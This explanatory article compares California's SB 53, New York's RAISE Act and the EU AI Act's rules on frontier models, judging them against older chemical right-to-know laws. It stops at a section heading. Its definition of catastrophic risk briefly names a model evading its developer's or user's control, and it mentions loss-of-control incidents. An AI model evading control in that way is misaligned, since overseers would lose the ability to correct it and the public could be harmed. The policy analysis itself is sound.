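# Frontier AI transparency laws and the public's right to know: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act

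## The three laws and how they came about

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models to disclose how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. California enacted the first such law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. New York followed in December 2025 with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The European Union had already included a chapter on general-purpose models in its much larger AI Act of 2024.

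Each law requires a company to publish some of what it knows about its models and to send some more, in confidence, to a government office. The company may keep the rest to itself. Older laws on chemicals and pollution had to make the same distinctions. Some of them are right-to-know laws, which entitle the public, not only officials, to information about a hazard that someone else creates or controls. Whether the AI laws do as much for the public depends a good deal on their definitions and on what legislators removed during the legislative process.

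### Frontier models, catastrophic risk and systemic risk

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which a computer adjusts a huge set of numbers (the model's weights) until the program performs well on many examples. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models, the state laws' term for models that learn from very broad data and can do a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (1 followed by 26 zeros). This threshold is a rough proxy for capability, since the most capable models have generally taken the most computing to train. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with over $500 million in revenue the year before.

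The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives "catastrophic risk" a narrow meaning, which New York later copied. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

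- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers only risks that combine harm of the required size, a single incident and the listed conduct, so it leaves a lot out. A chatbot whose bad medical advice injured thousands of people one at a time would not pose a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs step by step, using the model as a tool, is also hard to fit under the definition. The definition also excludes dangers from information available elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

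The scope is this narrow because of expert advice to focus on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited that advice in its analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025). A search engine can point someone to the names of deadly pathogens, but the committee worried that a model could guide the same person through making one.

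The EU's term, systemic risk, is wider and vaguer, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. It covers dangers that come with the most capable general-purpose models (roughly the EU's name for foundation models) and that could spread widely, harming public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model falls into this category if it matches the most advanced models in capability, which the Act presumes above 10^25 training operations, or if the Commission designates it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the EU's list includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which no American bill in the comparison covers.

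### California: a veto, a report and a thinner bill

SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, a failed bill that State Senator Scott Wiener carried through the California legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have set up a state board for frontier models, prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required developers to hire outside auditors. Developers would also have needed safety protocols in place before training began, including the means to shut a model down completely. Fines for a model that caused harm could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and 30% for a repeat offence.

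Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a disaster before acting, but objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted more evidence behind any such law, and asked for it from Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley.

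Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. The report takes no position on any particular bill and offers eight principles, summed up as "trust but verify". Trust here means relying on companies to publish information about their own systems, on the ground that they know most about them. For verification, the report recommends independent evaluation of safety claims, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm that appears after a model's release. It cites the tobacco industry as a warning, because the industry knew that smoking causes lung cancer and kept its research to itself.

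By then the argument over SB 1047 had already changed what legislators were willing to try. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability. SB 53, also by Wiener, fits that description. It requires large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, but it does not specify how safe a model must be. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises the risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents, as the law defines them, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

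The Assembly committee had passed an earlier version by ten votes to none. Amendments dated 5 September 2025 then cut the bill back, and the committee's analysis, written for a hearing six days later, lists the losses. The ones that matter most to the public's knowledge, or to the means of checking what companies publish, are these:

- Independent audits of compliance, which would have begun in 2030, disappeared.
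- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, and with them outside testers and auditors.
- Risk assessments of models in internal use (use inside the company, including of models it never releases) dropped out of the public disclosures. Cal OES receives summaries instead, and must keep them confidential.
- Some kinds of incident now count only if they do harm. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

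Lawmakers also made smaller cuts to the bill. The revenue threshold for a "large" developer rose from $100 million to $500 million. The Attorney General lost the power to change by regulation who the law covers, and the state's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature. The ban on false or misleading statements gained an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Cities and counties lost the power to regulate frontier models themselves.

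Removing the audits took away much of the verification in "trust but verify". The committee pointed out that the audits had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation. As enacted, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to state in each transparency report how far they took part, but it does not require the developer to use any. The committee's analysis also warns that the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release. The change on internal use fits poorly with that warning, because it leaves the public entitled to learn least about those risks.

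The committee wrote that SB 53 was narrowed to address opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) also reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and complained that a $1 million penalty was too much for what might be a paperwork error.

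Anthropic, the developer of Claude, supported the bill, but conceded in its letter to the committee that SB 53 would mostly formalise what it and several competitors already did. It argued for a law because companies under competitive pressure might otherwise disclose less as their models grew more powerful. That is a reasonable argument for a minimum standard, though it also suggests that the standard is close to what the more open companies already met. The legislature also found that voluntary reports were neither consistent nor sufficient across the industry, which is a second reason for a law.

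Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the official announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Governor of California, 2025), the three leaders of the working group welcomed a law that "moves us towards" the principles in their report, but they did not say it included everything they had recommended.

### New York: signed, then rewritten

New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. That version was tougher than California's law in places, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, against California's cap of $1 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to change it. According to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended act, Hochul objected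 in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals and replaces the article of law that the original RAISE Act created. The new article's definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident match California's, as do most of its publication duties. Accounts of the RAISE Act from 2025 therefore describe a text that will never take effect in that form.

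MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) notes that New York still kept several provisions of its own. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The amendment also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) with a general power to write rules under the act. According to DWT, the agency in charge in California has no such broad power. This rulemaking power may be the most important difference between the two laws, since the office may consider requiring more reporting or publication without going back to the legislature.

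### The European Union: broad duties and a voluntary code

The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when ChatGPT made general-purpose models a public issue, and in 2023 it hurried to add rules for them. According to CSIS, member states' governments were reluctant to place any burden on the most advanced developers. The resulting duties are short and broadly worded. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used in training. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity.

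The Act mostly leaves open how a company should meet these duties, and a code of practice fills the gap. Independent experts submitted the code to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Signing it is voluntary. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets the Act's duties, and in return it sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety and security report, called a model report, on each model with systemic risk.

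The similarity between the European and American rules is no coincidence, but CSIS doubts that California and New York simply copied the EU. The same companies, academics and campaign groups took part in both places. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was also a vice-chair of the group that drafted the European code's transparency chapter. The states' threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden, which the next administration rescinded.

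### What is in force in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026) and has been in force for nearly a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Its best-known effect was to delay the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into products, as Data Protection Report (2026) set out. The chapter on general-purpose models, which is separate from these rules on particular uses of AI, kept its dates. A timeline by SAIG, drawn up in June when the agreement was still provisional, lists the chapter's duties among those the omnibus left unchanged. Supervision of models did change, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)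 names a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the omnibus's main effects.

The original timetable for general-purpose models, which EUbusiness reported from the Commission's guidelines, therefore still holds. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

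| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
| Supervisor | Cal OES receives reports; the Attorney General enforces | New office within DFS; the Attorney General can sue | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Main public document | Frontier AI framework, with a transparency report for each new model | The same | Summary of training content |
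| Main confidential report | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months | The same, sent to the DFS office | Model report, under the code of practice |

The EU AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than the two state laws, but the only document the Act itself requires every developer to publish describes the model's training data, not how dangerous the model is.

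Illinois became the third state with such a law when it enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law is modelled largely on the California and New York laws, and it too takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, a requirement California had dropped from its own bill ten months earlier.

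No federal statute does what these laws do, and the federal government has been hostile to states that try to regulate AI themselves. In December 2025, President Donald Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge too burdensome, and DWT considered the California and New York laws possible prime targets. All three state laws were still on the books in late October, when the think tank AEI published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey of them.

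## What makes a right-to-know law work

Legislators required companies to disclose hazards long before frontier AI models existed. Two American chemical laws from 1986 and an environmental treaty from 1998 are good comparisons for the AI laws because their drafters also had to decide who receives the information, what triggers the duty to provide it, what a company may keep secret, and who can go to court if it discloses nothing.

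### Chemicals on a public form

In December 1984 a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, released a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. According to the Congressional Research Service (2009), the disaster led many members of Congress to back what became the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. The act, now the U.S. Code chapter *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know*, has separate rules for chemicals in storage, chemicals released by accident and chemicals released in a factory's routine operations.

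The storage rules apply before anything has gone wrong. Every March, a site that keeps hazardous chemicals must send an inventory to the state, the fire department and a local emergency planning committee, whose members include officials, plant owners, journalists and community groups. The inventory gives approximate locations and shows amounts as ranges. Anyone can write to the committee for a fuller version that lists each chemical at a particular site, and the committee has 45 days to respond. Requesters must give a reason only if the stock is under 10,000 pounds and the committee has no details of it on file.

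When a listed substance escapes, the owner must immediately alert the state and the local coordinator. The alert covers what escaped and how much, the known or expected health risks, and precautions such as evacuation. The owner must also provide a written follow-up, open to the public, as soon as practicable. These requirements do not apply if the release reaches only people on the site.

The act created the toxic chemical release form for routine pollution. Manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees must complete one each year for every listed chemical if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it, or make or process more than 25,000. The form states how much of the chemical went into the air, water and land, and a senior manager must certify that it is accurate and complete. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a single form, requires common units and must put the results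 in a public database. Residents can therefore compare a factory's releases with another factory's, or with its own from the year before.

As the Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* (2012) explains, the public can generally see whatever companies have to report about their chemicals, except for trade secrets. That exception is narrow. A company may withhold only the specific identity of a chemical, and must still name the general class it belongs to. It must also give the EPA the withheld name and an explanation that establishes four things:

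- the company has kept the identity confidential;
- no other law makes it public;
- disclosure would probably do substantial harm to the company's competitive position;
- a rival could not easily discover the identity by reverse engineering.

Any person can petition the EPA to release the name of a chemical that a company has withheld. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether the company's explanation for withholding it would be sufficient if true, and the dispute can end up in court. A company that makes a frivolous secrecy claim must pay $25,000. Even when a claim is valid, officials must tell the public about the chemical's health effects, and a doctor treating an exposed patient can obtain its name. The act makes a chemical's location on a site easier to keep secret. Officials must withhold it from the public whenever the owner asks, presumably because it would help a thief or a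 saboteur.

Anyone can sue a company that fails to submit its inventory, its release form or its follow-up notice after an accident. The plaintiff must give 60 days' notice and cannot sue if the EPA is already pursuing the case. The court can order the company to comply, impose penalties of up to $25,000 a day for a missing inventory or release form, and award legal costs. Citizens can also sue the EPA for failing to build the database, or a state governor for failing to give the public access. All of these grounds cover a complete failure to perform a duty, and the act has no separate ground for an inaccurate form submitted on time.

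### Warnings that anyone can enforce

California's Proposition 65, also passed in 1986, is simpler. A business must give a clear and reasonable warning before it knowingly and intentionally exposes anyone to a chemical that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. Government bodies and businesses with fewer than ten employees are exempt.

The most unusual exception in Section 25249.10 of the California Health and Safety Code is for harmless exposures, and it puts the burden of proof on the business. A business that gave no warning must show in court that none was necessary, with evidence as scientifically sound as the evidence used to list the chemical. It must show that a lifetime of exposure at the actual level would pose no significant risk if the chemical causes cancer, or that a thousand times the actual exposure would have no observable effect if the chemical causes reproductive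 harm.

Private citizens can enforce the law on the public's behalf. They must first give prosecutors and the business 60 days' notice, with a certificate stating that a qualified person has reviewed the evidence of exposure and that the case has merit. If no prosecutor takes up the case, they can sue and keep a quarter of any penalty. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. In a typical 2026 notice, the private enforcer CPA told a spinach packer and two other companies that it would sue over the lack of a warning on the packer's spinach.

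Such rewards also encourage weak claims. On its *Proposition 65* page, CalChamber, a business lobby that opposed SB 53, calls the law the most far-reaching consumer right-to-know law in the country and describes a campaign to return it to its "original intent". To limit weak claims, the statute requires the Attorney General to write to both sides if a case appears to have no merit, and a court must approve any settlement, including the lawyers' fees.

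Regulations by OEHHA, California's environmental health office, require that an ordinary person be likely to see, read and understand a Proposition 65 warning sign in a shop. But the statute does not require the business to publish how much of the chemical is present, so a warning gives a shopper little basis for comparing two products.

### A right to ask

Both American laws put duties on companies, while the *1998 Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making*, a treaty from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, puts them on governments. Governments need only "encourage" companies to inform the public directly. Anyone, of any nationality, can request environmental information that a public authority holds, without stating an interest in it. The authority has a month to provide it, or two if the request is large or complex.

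This approach matters for AI because, under all three AI laws, government offices will hold much information that they do not publish. Under the convention, an authority can refuse a request on grounds that include public security, intellectual property and commercial confidentiality. But it must interpret those grounds narrowly, weigh the public interest in disclosure, give written reasons and release whatever it can separate from the confidential part. It cannot use commercial confidentiality to withhold information on emissions that is relevant to protecting the environment. A requester can appeal a refusal to a court or another independent body, whose final decision binds the authority.

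One ground for refusal lets the authority withhold information that a company had no legal duty to supply, unless the company consents to its release. This ground doesn't cover reports that the law requires.

When a threat to health or the environment is imminent, authorities must immediately give the people it may affect all the information they hold that could help prevent or reduce the harm, without waiting for a request. Even this duty is subject to the exceptions for confidentiality and security.

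### From publication to action

These provisions determine who can obtain information, but not whether anyone uses it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) is the standard account of why some disclosure policies work and others do not, based on a comparison of eighteen policies, fifteen of them American. Its subject is "targeted transparency", in which a government makes an organisation publish particular facts for a particular purpose. The toxic chemical release form is one of its cases. The book uses "right to know" more narrowly, for laws that open up government in general, and treats warnings as a separate category because they give advice without the facts behind it.

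In Fung and colleagues' model, a company publishes information, people change what they do because of it, and the company notices and changes its own conduct. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades show the full cycle. Since 1998, restaurants have had to display a letter from A to C in the window, based on their latest hygiene inspection. Diners see the grade just as they are choosing where to eat, and managers soon notice if customers stay away. In most other places, inspection results stay in government files. Fung and colleagues call the Los Angeles system "doubly embedded" because the information has become part of the routine decisions of both diners and restaurants.

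The cycle can break at any step. A federal law makes large employers give 60 days' notice before they close a plant. The notice is simple and highly relevant to workers, but it comes after the company has decided, so they can do little to affect the decision. Workplace chemical sheets arrive in time but are hard to understand. One study found that workers understood only about 60% of their contents. The Transparency Policy Project, run by the same researchers, adds that companies may try to manipulate a disclosure system and that some people have no real choice.

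People who never read a disclosure can still benefit from it if someone else does. Since 1975 American banks have had to publish data on who gets their mortgages. Few applicants look at the data, but economists and community groups used them to show racial discrimination, and the groups then pressed banks to lend more fairly. Banks were especially responsive when they wanted to merge, because another law then required them to meet standards for lending in their communities. The toxic release data also depend on such intermediaries. Fung and colleagues judged that the data had little effect on ordinary people's decisions, partly because house-hunters seldom come across them and partly because the number of pounds released does not show how dangerous a chemical is.

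Much of a disclosure law's design is decided by politics. Once companies see that they will have to disclose something, they tend to fight over how much. Something close to this happened with SB 53, which lost its requirements for audits and for public reporting on internal use. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. In the systems that grew stronger, organised groups used the information, and at least some of the companies disclosing it benefited.

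### Eight tests

The older laws and this theory suggest eight tests for a right-to-know law. Five-digit section numbers beginning with 11 are from the 1986 act, and those beginning with 25249 are from Proposition 65.

1. The public is the default recipient: section 11044 opens inventories, release forms and follow-up notices to anyone.
2. The hazard triggers disclosure, not only harm already done: section 11022 requires inventories of chemicals that have never leaked.
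3. The law covers everyone who creates the hazard: section 11002 applies to any site with more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance, whatever the size of its owner.
4. The information is standardised and comparable: section 11023 requires a uniform form and common units.
5. Secrecy is an exception that the company must justify and others can have reviewed: section 11042 lets anyone challenge a trade-secret claim.
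6. Someone other than the company can check its claims: section 25249.10 makes a business that considers an exposure harmless prove it in court.
7. Members of the public can enforce the law: sections 11046 and 25249.7 allow private lawsuits.
8. The information arrives in time and in usable form: Article 5 of the Aarhus Convention requires immediate release, in an imminent threat, of whatever could help people protect themselves.

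None of the older laws passes all eight tests. Small manufacturers do not have to file the toxic chemical release form, and Fung and colleagues point out that the government has no systematic way to audit the forms it receives. Reported pollution has sometimes dropped suddenly just because a company changed its estimation method. Proposition 65 does poorly on comparability, and the Aarhus Convention covers only information that a public authority already has. An AI law could therefore fail one or two of the tests and still count as a right-to-know law, but one that failed most of them would be a system for informing officials.

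### Is the yardstick fair?

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, is the best-known attack on this approach. They argue that legislators like disclosure because it seems cheap and meets little opposition, but that it usually fails. People given loan terms or medical consent forms mostly do not read them, do not understand them, or cannot use them to make a better decision. Each new form also leaves people less attention for the others, so better drafting will not solve the problem.

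Much of this is hard to dispute, and *Full Disclosure* describes many similar failures. But the criticism applies most strongly to disclosures meant to help individuals make their own choices. Few people will read a frontier AI framework before using a chatbot, and the AI laws do not depend on their doing so. The readers who matter are researchers, journalists, business customers and legislators, who can use the disclosures as community groups used the mortgage data. This answers the objection only in part, since these readers need time, money and expertise, and no law guarantees that they will do this work. They also need standard formats and claims they can check, which makes both more important.

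Another objection is that SB 53 has a different purpose. The working group that advised Governor Newsom recommended rules that help governments learn enough to make better rules later, which Bommasani and colleagues call "evidence-generating policy". Such a law could succeed by keeping a few officials well informed, so it might seem odd to rate it lower because citizens cannot sue under it.

The working group, however, expected transparency to inform consumers and the public as well as future policymakers. Under a single section of the U.S. Code, the 1986 act's release forms are likewise meant both to inform people about pollution and to "aid in the development of appropriate regulations". It is also hard to see how voters could judge how legislators interpreted the evidence if only officials had seen it. The objection does limit what a low score means. The tests measure what the public gets,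 so a law could score badly and still be useful to a government.

Keeping information from the public does not necessarily give officials better evidence. In the late 1990s the Institute of Medicine, a US national advisory body, reported that hospital mistakes killed at least 44,000 people a year. It wanted hospitals to publish errors that caused death or serious injury. American doctors objected that publicity would drive their colleagues to hide mistakes. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, the last chapter of *Full Disclosure*, describes how medical lobbies defeated the proposal. Six years later, virtually all of this information was still in hospital files, if anyone had collected it at all, so keeping it from patients had not produced a good record for officials either. The doctors' argument still has some force wherever an organisation is the only one to know of its own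 mistake.

The most difficult objection is that nobody can measure the chance that a model will help someone make a pathogen, whereas a factory can measure what goes up its chimney. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age* lists six conditions under which disclosure works best, and one is that people agree on how to measure the problem. One of the clearest failures the book describes looks uncomfortably similar to the AI case. In 2002 the US government introduced colour-coded terrorism alerts, which ranked the danger from green to red but left people unsure what the threat was or what to do about it.

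The older laws deal more in facts than the AI laws do, but they also involve some estimating and forecasting. The 1986 act requires no new measurements from factories and accepts "reasonable estimates" where data are not readily available. The EPA can add a chemical to the list if scientists reasonably anticipate that it will cause cancer, without proof that it has. To use Proposition 65's exception for harmless exposures, a business has to project the effects of lifetime exposure to the chemical. The Aarhus Convention covers activities "likely to affect" the environment, as well as the assumptions behind official decisions.

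Much of what an AI company knows is also ordinary fact, such as which tests it ran, what the results were, which safeguards were on and what went wrong. The terrorism alerts gave the public a conclusion without these kinds of facts. A law can require companies to report the facts in a standard form and let them make their own forecasts, provided they also publish their assumptions. Still, the objection does change what comparability can mean. AI risk has no common unit, whereas chemicals can be reported in pounds (although, as Fung and colleagues note, pounds leave out toxicity and exposure). Comparability for AI therefore has to mean that companies answer the same questions and describe their methods well enough for an outsider to compare the answers.

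Another of the six conditions, that it be acceptable for some people to end up safer than others, is a problem for any AI disclosure law, however well designed. Congress banned leaded petrol rather than labelling it and letting drivers choose, because lead can seriously damage children's nervous systems and legislators would not accept some communities breathing more of it than others. Catastrophic AI risk resembles lead in this respect. Avoiding a careless company's chatbot does not protect someone from a pathogen that the company's model helped to create.

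Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) observe in *Targeting Transparency* that governments often turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. California arrived at SB 53 in roughly this way, after Newsom vetoed the stricter SB 1047. The researchers regard disclosure as a complement to other regulation, not a replacement for it. Even a law that passed all eight tests would not settle how much catastrophic risk a company may impose on everyone else.

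## Which companies and models are covered

Like the chemical law of 1986, the AI laws first set a quantity threshold, in this case for the amount of computing used to train a model. California and New York then add a test of the developer's revenue, while the EU lets officials include models below its threshold.

### Counting the computing

A company becomes a frontier developer under the state laws as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. Under California's law, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. New York copied this wording. A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

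A common rule of thumb puts training compute at about 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the same formula. Three imaginary models show how it works:

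| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the states' 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 2.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The rule is an approximation. It suits "dense" language models, which use all their parameters for every token, but overestimates the computing for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It also leaves out the computing used for reinforcement learning, in which a model may make many attempts at each problem. The first model in the table is 10^24 operations short of the EU threshold, so it would reach the threshold with reinforcement learning that used a ninth as much computing as its original training.

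A company that knows what hardware it used can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, which is wide enough to put the first model on either side of 10^25. The state laws don't specify an estimation method or a margin of error.

Outsiders often have to guess which models are covered. CSIS reported that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concluded that the state laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That is probably too few companies, because it leaves out Anthropic, and CSIS itself says the reported hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model led the White House to consider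 reviewing models before release.

New York will make it easier to check which companies are covered. Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and the office must publish a list of those that have filed. SB 53 doesn't require a similar list.

### The $500 million line

The revenue test for a "large" frontier developer also counts the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A small laboratory owned by a technology giant therefore counts as large. Money raised from investors is not revenue, so a start-up can raise billions and still fall below the threshold if it sells very little.

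Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large one must also:

- publish and follow a frontier AI framework;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and their results, in the transparency report;
- send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

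The basic report gives the developer's website and a means of contact, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A reader couldn't learn from it whether the model is dangerous. Only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules, so, as the law firm Davis Polk points out, New York's act provides no enforcement against smaller developers that make false statements about catastrophic risk.

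California's legislators wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but a company that trains a model with 10^26 operations is hardly behind the frontier and is currently unlikely to be small in the usual sense. SB 1047 paired the same number of operations with a training cost of at least $100 million.

The New York State Senate's original RAISE bill defined a large developer as a company that had spent more than $5 million on computing to train at least one frontier model and more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the 2026 amendment replaced this with the revenue test. The older test was better suited to a right-to-know law, because a company's spending on training is a better indication of the hazard it creates than its sales are.

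### The EU's two tiers

The EU has no revenue test. The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computing. A model that can do only one thing, such as transcribe speech, is not general-purpose even if it passes the threshold. All three models in the table would probably count as general-purpose, so even the developer of the smallest would have to publish a summary of its training content, though that developer would have no duties on systemic risk.

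The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The developer can contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk.

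The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. That panel had a chair and a vice-chair by November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

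### Risks and institutions the state laws leave out

The exclusions from the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk narrow the dangers that a developer has to assess and report, but they do not exempt any model or company from the laws.

The exclusion for **publicly available information** does not apply if the only other source is a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on it just because a rival's chatbot provides the same information. The exclusion also covers only information, so help that a textbook cannot give, such as working out why a particular experiment failed, seems to remain within the definition.

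SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, which could include military use of a model. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The exclusion for federal activity is the hardest to reconcile with a right to know, because an accident could hurt the public just as badly no matter who was using the model.

**Other software.** Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model made no material contribution to it.

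A fall in share prices does not count as damage, but the destruction of valuable data might, because "property" includes intangible property.

New York's act also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium, and accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. The research exemption would not cover a university's business of selling access to a frontier model. The act's definition of a "person" also appears to leave out government bodies. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no explicit exemption for academic institutions. This difference matters little while few universities can afford to train a frontier model.

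### Before a model is released

The definition of a frontier developer applies from the start of training, so a company can meet it months before anyone outside the company uses its model. The duty to publish a transparency report begins only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving outside experts access mainly to test the model does not count as deployment. A release to selected customers normally does, if they use the model for their own work.

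The state laws cover unreleased models, but the public may see no report on them. A large developer must still publish a framework that covers internal use and the security of unreleased weights. But the framework describes the company's general approach and need not reveal that a particular model exists. The company's summaries of the risks of internal use go to the state in confidence.

This timing makes sense for information that helps customers choose a product, but less sense for information about catastrophic risk. Someone could steal a model, or its developer could lose control of it, before any customer has seen it. The 1986 act requires chemical inventories even if no chemicals have been sold or leaked.

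The European Commission treats a model's development as one life cycle that starts with its main training run, and expects the developer to assess systemic risks throughout. Developers must publish a summary of training content only for models on the EU market. However, the Commission considers a model used internally to be on the market if that use is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that a company used only for its own research would probably not meet this test.

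### Changing the thresholds

California must review its definitions every year but has no quick way to change them. Starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

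New York's office must include any recommended changes to the act in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028. Its rulemaking power does not expressly extend to the 10^26 or $500 million thresholds, so a rule that changed them would be open to challenge in court. A rule on how companies should calculate their training compute would be easier to defend.

The European Commission has more power. It can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. It can also add benchmarks, so that the test depends less on computing. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still gives 10^25.

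### Small, open and foreign models

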